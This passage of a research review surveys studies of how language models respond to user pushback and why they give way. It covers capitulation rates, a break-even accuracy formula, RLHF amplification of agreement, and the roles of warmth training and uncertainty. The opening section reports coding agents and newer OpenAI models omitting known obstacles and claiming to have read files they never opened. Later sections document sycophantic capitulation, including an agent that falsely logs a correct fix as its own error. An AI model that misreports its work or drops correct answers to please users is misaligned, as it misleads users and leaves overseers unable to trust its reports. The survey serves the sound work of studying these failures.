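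OpenAI's newest models have become worse at reporting such gaps. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main finding that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A missing file is one such obstacle.

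The models had information about the obstacles, so missing information cannot explain the omissions. The finding compares what GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra left out of their reports. It does not mean that GPT-6.2 has gone back to inventing content as o3 did.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in slightly more than half of all runs, the agent skipped files without saying so.

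Agents that overstated their work missed the defects the researchers had planted in the material almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. Unread files probably explain much of this difference, because an agent is unlikely to find a defect in a file it never opened. Honest reporting would not have uncovered those defects, but the user would have known which files still needed checking.

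## What happens to an answer when the user objects

A model can answer a question correctly and then give a false answer in its next message. Pushback is a user message that questions or rejects the model's answer, with or without offering a different one. It has four possible outcomes.

| | Right after pushback | Wrong after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Correct answer kept | Capitulation |
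| Wrong at first | Correction | Wrong answer kept, or swapped for another wrong one |

Capitulation, which means dropping a correct answer for a wrong one, creates a hallucination, since a false answer is a hallucination even if the model gave it only because the user objected. Correction removes a hallucination by replacing a wrong answer with the right one.

A model can also withdraw a right answer without replacing it, which deprives the user of correct information but is not a hallucination. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested what happens when a user insists on a wrong answer even though the model has complete evidence for the right one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gave up 67 of 468 right answers. It abstained in 34 of those cases, so fewer than half of the lost answers became hallucinations. It adopted the user's answer in 19 cases, gave some other wrong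 answer in 12 and gave no single answer in 2.

### Apologies that change nothing

An apology is poor evidence that a model has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 210 questions and then challenged every answer, with wording from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Of the 32,340 replies, 33% contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology.

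Keeping the claim was usually right on the factual questions, since about 96% of the first answers to them were correct. But apologising for a mistake that never happened is misleading, even if the model then repeats its correct answer. A user who reads only the first line, "You're right, I apologise for the error", may conclude that the model has retracted the answer.

### The FlipFlop experiment

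*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, an early large measurement of pushback. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, completed seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether an argument was logically valid. The researchers then challenged each answer in one of five ways. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

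Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 6 points. Most of its first answers were right, so even a low rate of change meant it abandoned many right answers. And when a question has more than two options, a model that drops a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Accuracy fell by 8 points after "Are you sure?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" It fell by 18 when the user also claimed a doctorate in linguistics, so the credential seems to have added nothing to the effect of plain disagreement.

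These models already sometimes changed an answer without apologising, or apologised without changing it. Claude 2 changed its answer in 57% of conversations and apologised in 14%, while the smallest Llama 2 model changed its answer in 69% and apologised in 93%.

None of the five challenges in FlipFlop named a different answer. But three of the seven tasks had only two possible answers, so rejecting one implied the other. FlipFlop therefore cannot fully separate the effect of an objection from the effect of a suggested answer.

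### Objecting and supplying an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two by keeping the question and the first answer the same and changing only the user's second message. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 200 short-answer trivia questions. The model initially got 119 right and 81 wrong. The percentages below are calculated from Tran's counts.

| The user's second message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
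|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 12 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| Says the answer is correct | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| Says the answer is wrong and offers no other | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |
| States the right answer | 10 (8%) | 57 (70%) |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 15 (13%) | 65 (80%) |
| States a wrong answer | 77 (65%) | 1 (1%) |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives another wrong one | 30 (25%) | 0 |

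When the user objected and supplied an answer, the model mostly switched to it, whether it was right or wrong. When the user objected without supplying one, the model corrected 12 wrong answers and made 71 right ones wrong. The model also seemed to lose 15 right answers when the user supplied the right one, but most of these are scoring errors, because the first answer was already an acceptable variant.

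Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer the user supplies, not because of the objection. That is a fair account of corrections, but it understates the harm done by an objection that supplies no answer. The model lost 71 right answers after such an objection, nearly as many as the 77 it lost when the user plainly stated a wrong answer. In some of the 71 cases, the model may have withdrawn its answer without giving another, since the scoring counted any reply without the right answer as wrong. Oddly, the model lost only 30 right answers when the user stated a wrong answer and also accused it of a mistake, and Tran's results do not explain why.

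The difference between supplying an answer and not supplying one persisted when the wording changed. When Tran tried 27 everyday paraphrases of the messages, the model corrected its answer on 27.5% of all questions if the paraphrase named the right answer, and on 2.6% if it named none. Tran also compared models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on several sets of 200 questions. In the 12 listed combinations of model and question set, saying that the answer was wrong and giving the right one produced 48 to 116 corrections, while asking again produced 0 to 11.

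Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same effect with multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-3B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when the objection named no answer and 78% when it named the right one. When the model's first answer was right, naming a particular wrong answer raised the share of cases in which it switched to that answer from 19% to 44%. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer made the models 14 to 49 percentage points more likely to settle on it.

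Qwen2.5-3B followed right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but this may reflect weaker support for the answers it got wrong, which would make them easier to change, rather than good judgement. When the user simply stated an answer, Tran's model distinguished little between right and wrong ones. It adopted 70% of the right answers and gave up its own right answer for 65% of the wrong ones. A model's agreement with a user's suggestion is therefore very weak evidence that the suggestion is right. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) similarly found that, among seven widely used assistants, a model that readily changed its answers did not necessarily accept only correct suggestions.

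### Errors that survive a second attempt

Tran also examined persistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeated when the user asked again. The table shows what share of these errors each kind of third message corrected. The last two columns come from a test in which the user gave the model one sentence from a document about the question.

| | Persistent errors | Asked again | New chat | Told the right answer | Sentence with the answer | Sentence without it |
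|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 78% | 67% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 89% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 92% | 69% | 11% |

Mistral's figure of 72% is too high because the model sometimes named the right answer and then rejected it. A closer reading of its replies lowered the figure to 55%.

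The first two remedies, asking again and starting a new chat, had little chance of working. The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. A new chat with the same question would nearly always produce the same answer because the software always picked the most probable token. Commercial assistants usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a new chat with one of them could produce a different answer.

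When offered the option to abstain, the model corrected none of the 81 errors in the main set but abstained on 94% of them, which greatly reduced hallucination. But it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

Pasting in a source to settle a dispute can do more harm than good if the source is on the right topic but does not contain the fact in question. A sentence that contained the answer corrected about seven in ten persistent errors. A related sentence without the answer corrected few of them, and made the models lose between 22% and 70% of the answers they had previously got right and kept.

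### Room to reconsider

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about empty objections. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a limit, after which the software read off the model's final choice of letter. Lee compared a limit of 96 tokens, enough for a few sentences, with one of 1,024.

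| | Limit in tokens | First accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
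| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With the short limit, pushback left accuracy about the same or slightly lower, and only Qwen3-8B's loss was statistically significant. With the long limit, all three Qwen results became significant gains. Most of the difference came from a steep rise in corrections, while capitulations changed much less.

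Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers on MMLU, more than guessing alone would explain. A model that abandoned every wrong answer and chose at random among the other three options would correct a third of them, and Qwen3-4B kept some of its wrong answers.

Truncation also affected individual replies. At the 1,024-token limit, Qwen3-4B lost 12.4% of its right answers when it finished its reply, compared with 38.7% when the limit cut the reply off. Harder questions probably produce longer replies, so truncation may not explain the whole gap.

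Forcing a short reply can also make capitulation more common. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the user argued for a wrong answer with an invented reason. Llama-3.1-8B capitulated 60% of the time when the length of its reply was unrestricted and 80% when the user demanded a single letter. FlipFlop limited replies to 200 tokens, but the median reply to a challenge was only 36 words, so those models rarely came close to the limit.

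Making a model less willing to change its answers does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its capitulation rate was 6.1%. Lee eliminated capitulation by altering the model's internal activity, but this also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

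### The break-even rule

Whether pushback helps overall depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the pushback, *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and *k* the share of its right answers that it loses. After the pushback, the model still has the right answers it kept, *a*(1 − *k*), and has gained the ones it corrected, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the original accuracy gives:

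change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The change is positive when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ak*, which rearranges to:

*a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A model that starts above it becomes less accurate after pushback, because it has too few wrong answers for its corrections to offset the right answers it abandons.

Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, with the long limit, had *a* = 0.859, *c* = 0.496 and *k* = 0.036. Accuracy changed by 0.141 × 0.496 − 0.859 × 0.036, or 0.070 − 0.031, a gain of 3.9 points. Per 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 70 of its 141 wrong answers and changed about 31 of its 859 right answers to wrong ones. Its break-even accuracy was 93%, above its actual 86%.

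OLMo-2-7B on the same test had *a* = 0.766, *c* = 0.368 and *k* = 0.128. The change is 0.234 × 0.368 − 0.766 × 0.128, or 0.086 − 0.098, a loss of 1.2 points. The model was almost three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, but its score still fell because it started with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones. The loss is small enough to be due to chance.

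The same formula fits Tran's empty objection. Accuracy started at 59.5% (*a*). After the objection, 14.8% of wrong answers became right (*c*) and 59.7% of right answers became wrong (*k*), so accuracy fell to 30%. At those rates, the objection would have helped only a model that began with fewer than 20% of its answers right.

Lee says that the rule predicts the net effect, but it only calculates the exact change from *c* and *k* after someone has measured them. Rates measured on one set of questions do not carry over to another. For example, Qwen3-4B lost 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU and 3.6% on ARC-Challenge. The rule is most useful as a warning against judging a model by its capitulation rate alone.

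### Why the two studies disagree about self-repair

After an objection that gave no new information, Tran's main model corrected 15% of its wrong answers, while Lee's models corrected up to half. One likely reason for the difference is the kind of question. A model can check a multiple-choice science answer by working through the problem or eliminating options. It has much less to work through when it is recalling a fact, and reasoning barely helped in Li's tests of obscure facts.

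A second advantage of multiple choice is that the right answer is already in the prompt. Tran found that models correct themselves mainly when someone supplies the right answer, and each question in Lee's tests listed it with three wrong ones.

The two studies also differed in reply length. Tran's questions called for short answers, and the protocol never asked the models to reason. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the correction rates for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were 12% to 22%, in line with Tran's 15%. Tran also tested school mathematics problems, which can be reasoned through, under the short-answer rule. "Try again" corrected only 10% of the persistent errors, compared with 44% when the user gave the right answer. These results suggest that brevity explains at least part of the disagreement between the studies.

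The missing experiment would ask for recalled facts without showing options and give the model plenty of room to reply. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers some stored facts, which is a reason to expect more corrections in that experiment than Tran observed. For facts the model never stored, extra room should help only if it leads the model to abstain.

### Larger models

Both studies used small open models. The evidence for larger models is mixed and depends on how the objection is worded. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 difficult mathematics and reasoning questions, replying to their answers with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

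| | Right at first, of 200 | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" | Corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when the user expressed doubt but lost 71% of its right answers when the user flatly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 lost 54% when the user expressed doubt and 23% when the user contradicted it. A benchmark that used only one of these messages would rank the two models differently depending on which message it used.

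Llama 4 Scout, the least accurate of the four models, gained accuracy after both messages. It corrected only 9% of its wrong answers after "Are you sure?", but it had 127 of them, so its corrections outnumbered the right answers it abandoned. Gemini 3 Pro had a first accuracy of 84.5%. It gained from doubt, when its break-even accuracy was 95%, and lost slightly from contradiction, when its break-even accuracy was 81%.

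GPT-5.2's 72 lost answers are hard to reconcile with Alnasser and colleagues' results, in which the same model abandoned its original claim in only 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate of the 14 models. The questions were very different, and models change their answers under pushback less often when the facts are easy to check. Each study also ran the model only once per conversation, so repeating the studies would be more useful than trying to explain the difference.

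On easier mathematics, the same Claude model rarely gave up a right answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) used 2,511 school-level problems and three follow-ups, one of which suggested a wrong number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 98% of its right answers and GPT-4o at least 99%. But GPT-4o also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers and corrected only about 5% to 10%.

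A reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did the reverse. It corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers, an excellent rate on its own, but it kept only 57% of its right ones after "Are you sure?" Since 95% of its first answers were right, the formula gives an accuracy of about 57% after pushback. Formatting may explain some of that fall, because the scoring counted a reply without a clearly marked final number as wrong.

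Size seems to help within a family of models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger versions gave way up to 81% less often than smaller ones under repeated pressure, and reasoning versions up to 22% less often. Typical reductions may be smaller.

When a model works as an agent, giving in to a false objection can corrupt its records as well as its answers. In one coding task from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user falsely claimed that a correct fix broke a rule. Claude Sonnet 5 left the fix in place and asked for the text of the rule. A Qwen model accepted the accusation and recorded the correct fix as its own mistake. That record is also a hallucination, and anyone who reads it later will have no reason to doubt it.

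### Chinese assistants and real search questions

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of user influence on factual answers. It put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries to each of three models, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with and without a line stating what the user believed. The models could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". This was not pushback in the strict sense, because the belief came with the question and the models had no earlier answer to revise.

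The table shows the results with reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the figure without a stated belief, followed by the figure with a wrong one.

| | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 61.3% → 56.1% | 29.3% → 41.4% | 9.5% → 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.7% → 54.8% | 19.9% → 26.9% | 23.3% → 18.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 62.8% → 63.0% | 21.1% → 31.1% | 16.1% → 5.9% |

Doubao's wrong answers rose by 10 points because it stopped abstaining, but its accuracy did not fall, so a test that reported only accuracy would have found no effect. Its hallucination rate rose from 57% to 84% by the measure that Artificial Analysis uses, which is wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly.

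When the stated belief was correct, Doubao's abstentions fell by a similar amount and its right answers rose by 10 points. It seems to have adopted whatever the user believed on many of the questions it was unsure of. This is deference, the adoption of a user's answer to a question the model cannot solve itself. It differs from capitulation, in which the model gives up a correct answer.

Reasoning made all three models more likely to defer to a user's wrong belief on questions they had marked as uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer in 56% of these cases. But reasoning also made all three less likely to change a right answer to "Uncertain". Some answers would have changed if the question had simply been asked again, so the overall shares in the table are more reliable than these transition rates.

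Liu and colleagues then added an instruction to agree with the user only if the facts supported it. With reasoning on, Qwen-Plus recovered fully, from 56.1% right to 63.3%. Doubao with reasoning off instead became more cautious, answering "Uncertain" half the time. Its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 12.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%. It lost roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, a tradeoff that is good for medical questions but perhaps poor for trivia.

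## Agreeableness training and uncertainty as causes of giving way

There are two competing explanations for why a model gives way to a user. The first is post-training. People tend to rate a reply highly when it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. The second is uncertainty, since a model that cannot work out an answer or check the user's has little basis for disagreeing with a user who sounds sure.

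If agreeableness training causes a model to give way, the model should sometimes drop answers that it reliably gets right, and it should side with users even on matters of taste. If uncertainty is the only cause, the model should keep every answer it can check and give way only on the rest. Extra reasoning should also stop it from giving way whenever that reasoning leads to the correct answer.

### What raters reward

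Post-training from human feedback starts with people reading two replies to the same message and choosing the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score any reply. They then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. If raters favour agreement, replies that agree with the user will score higher.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bias in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen, which was roughly as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

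Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But the effect was small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful replies.

The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they picked a convincing reply that agreed with the user from 4,096 attempts. This reply outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but the comparison was uneven because only the agreeing reply argued its case. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

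Human raters also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so a good argument may have persuaded them. Preference data can therefore reward agreement even when nobody wants flattery, because raters have gaps in their knowledge.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-analyzed three preference datasets and found that the replies raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preferring agreement when the user is right does not teach a model sycophancy.

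### How a small preference can grow

A preference of a few percentage points seems too weak to explain a model that abandons correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can enlarge it. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

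P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Training then makes high-reward replies more probable while limiting how much the model can change. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* measures how strongly training favours reward.

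Let *p* be the share of replies that agreed with a user's false belief before this training, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average values of *e*^(*βr*) among agreeing and correcting replies. Then:

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

*Z* is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over all replies. Agreement rises whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The figures below are calculated from the formula for raters who choose agreement 56% of the time, assuming for simplicity that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. The values of *β* are illustrative.

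| Agreement before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 20% | 24% | 46% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 3% | 10% |

A mild preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. The table also shows how the two explanations are connected, since training can increase agreement most where the original model was uncertain. Shapira and colleagues point out that the amplification almost vanishes when the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. Even so, strong enough training raises the 1% case to 10%.

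Agreement does not always gain from winning most comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of three corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a fourth. The average log-odds are then negative, so the reward favours correction on average. When *β* is large, the replies with the highest rewards matter most, so a few exceptionally good flattering replies could reverse the result.

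The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and the reward models scored all 128. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and correction had the higher average on the rest.

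In the next test, a model wrote several replies to each question, and the one with the highest reward was kept. With more replies to choose from, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies earned higher rewards and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. After reinforcement learning, the model also agreed with users' errors more often than before.

Results from real training are mixed, however. Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that it increasingly slanted feedback towards the user's taste and repeated users' mistakes. But sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so pretraining or training on sample conversations must have contributed. Using the preference model from the reinforcement learning stage to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model also reduced the adoption of users' wrong answers.

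### Training for warmth

Developers can also produce agreement without rewarding it. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 assistant replies from real conversations warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using rater comparisons or rewards.

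The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average was 7.4 points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

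So most of the harm did not depend on the user's belief, since the warm models were already less accurate on plain questions and a wrong belief added a few more points of error. To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply lost ability.

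This is strong evidence that a change in manner can change which claims a model presents as true. One possible reason is that warmth and frankness often conflict in human writing, so a model that learns to imitate warmth becomes less frank. The experiment does not show how much ordinary post-training makes models agree with users, because commercial developers use more elaborate methods and can train against the side effect.

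In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. OpenAI's diagnosis of one update is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but the company could examine training data that outside researchers could not.

### Making the user's answer harder to check

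The best evidence that uncertainty causes models to give way comes from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), which studied eight current models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model was tested on 200 questions under 13 kinds of pressure. After the model answered a question, the user argued for a particular answer in three more messages, beginning with a remark such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". On questions with a known answer, the user's answer was always wrong.

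Two other models graded every reply, and three human annotators agreed with the models' shared verdict in 118 of 120 sampled cases. The main measure is the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, excluding those in which it endorsed that answer from the start. The figure for linear equations is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Kind of question | What it takes to reject the user's answer | Ended with the user's answer |
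|---|---|---|
| Well-known and clinical facts | Recalling one fact | 1.3% |
| Shallow logic puzzles | Reading one clue | 6.4% |
| Systems of linear equations | Substituting into one equation | 6.4% |
| Deep logic puzzles | Combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody has measured | Nothing to check against | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | Nothing to check against | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | Nothing to check against | 77.0% |

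Each puzzle gives a list of clues about a row of houses, and the researchers asked two questions about the same list, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In one puzzle, the first question is about the Swede's colour. The user insists on red, but a single clue states that it is white. The other question asks which pet the Dane owns. The user says a dog, and ruling that out requires combining four clues. A program confirmed the smallest number of clues that could refute each wrong answer.

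Every model gave way more often on the deep question than on the paired shallow one, by 7 to 43 percentage points. Across the models, the rate rose from 6.4% when the refutation needed one clue to 48.0% when it needed 12 or 16. Since both questions used the same clues and the same pressure, neither the user's manner nor a general tendency to agree can explain the difference.

Checking an answer to the linear equations is much easier than finding one. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a long calculation, but one failed equation is enough to reject a wrong solution. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of these systems, yet it ended with the user's answer in only 1.2% of conversations. This suggests that a model can resist a wrong answer without having the right one. But in 27.6% of conversations it endorsed the user's answer at some point and later withdrew the endorsement,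 so its resistance was less steady than its final answers suggest.

Counting only final answers understates how often models give way, most of all for GPT-5.6-Luna. On deep puzzles, it ended with the user's answer 12.5% of the time but endorsed that answer at some point 59.8% of the time. Someone who stopped reading after the second reply would have got many more wrong answers than someone who read to the end.

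### Puzzles a model can and cannot solve

Yang and colleagues also split the deep puzzles by whether the model could solve them without pressure. They gave each model the same puzzle in 13 conversations, and the model always gave a first answer before any objection. For each conversation, they classified the puzzle using the first answers from the other 12. They called it solvable if at least 80% of those answers were right and unsolvable if at most 20% were.

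Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about solvable puzzles (11 of 310), classed here as capitulation, and in 35.5% of those about unsolvable puzzles (114 of 321), classed as deference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 1 of 80 conversations about solvable puzzles and 13 of 24 about unsolvable ones.

By the paper's counts, models gave way in about 309 conversations on deep puzzles, and only 125 of those fall in either group. The other 184 came from 411 conversations outside both groups, mostly about puzzles that a model solved some of the time. This rate of about 45% is higher than the rate for puzzles models could not solve at all, perhaps because a model whose answers vary is easier to persuade than one that keeps making the same mistake. In these cases the model may well have had the right answer before it gave way, so some of them are capitulations under uncertainty.

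If the models give way because they can't solve the puzzles, they should stop giving way once they can. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna again at maximum reasoning.

| Deep puzzles | Solved at first, reasoning off | Solved at first, maximum reasoning | Gave way, reasoning off | Gave way, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.9% | 100% | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.4% | 98.1% | 12.5% | 0% |

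In 1,196 conversations about puzzles and systems of equations, neither model ever ended with the user's wrong answer. Some of Claude's improvement comes from missing data, because its replies to the largest problems often exceeded the 64,000-token limit and were left out of the results. Its rate fell by 19.2 points overall, but by only 7.8 points on the conversations it completed under both settings. Still, none of the remaining cases contradicts the prediction.

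These puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so the result does not carry over to facts that a model never learned.

### Answers that never vary

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty directly by asking each model the same multiple-choice question many times, usually 100. If it chose option *a* in a share *p*(*a*) of its answers, its uncertainty in bits was:

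*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

*H* is 0 if every answer is the same, 1 if the model splits evenly between two options and 2 if it splits evenly among four. The user then proposed a different option, which was always wrong, and the model had to choose between it and its first answer without reasoning. The table gives the average share of switches for seven models.

| Subject | Answers never varied (*H* = 0) | Answers varied (*H* > 0) |
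|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain, in all four subjects. In economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the questions it always answered the same way and 77% of the others. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4 in diagnosis, at 17% and 18%, and nearly absent for Olmo 3.1 32B in two of the subjects.

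Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they include uncertain cases. But in their own figures, leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points in each subject. The drop is small because most answers never varied, and models still abandoned many of those.

They attribute all switching at *H* = 0 to sycophancy learned in post-training, a stronger claim than the data support. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and probably often does on expert-level medical questions. If it then switches to another wrong answer, it does not discard any knowledge. The study also tested only post-trained models, so it cannot show that post-training caused the switching. They name a comparison with base models as future work.

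*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* required the model's answers to be right as well as steady, which explains much of the gap between these rates and the 3.5% for solvable puzzles. The two tests also used different questions and wordings, so the rates would probably differ even under the same definition.

### Where nothing can be checked

Uncertainty explains little about the last three rows of the table of question types. Nobody can verify whether a tired user should take a warm bath or a slow walk, yet models sided with the user on such choices 77.0% of the time, compared with only 13.1% on contested policies. Endorsing a bath is often sensible and is not a hallucination, but the contrast shows how freely models agree when no rule of accuracy or neutrality constrains them.

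Models also differ widely on the same questions.

| Ended by endorsing the user's position | Unmeasured quantities | Contested policies | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.7% | 16.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 21.4% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 51.4% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6% | 2.3% | 99.5% |

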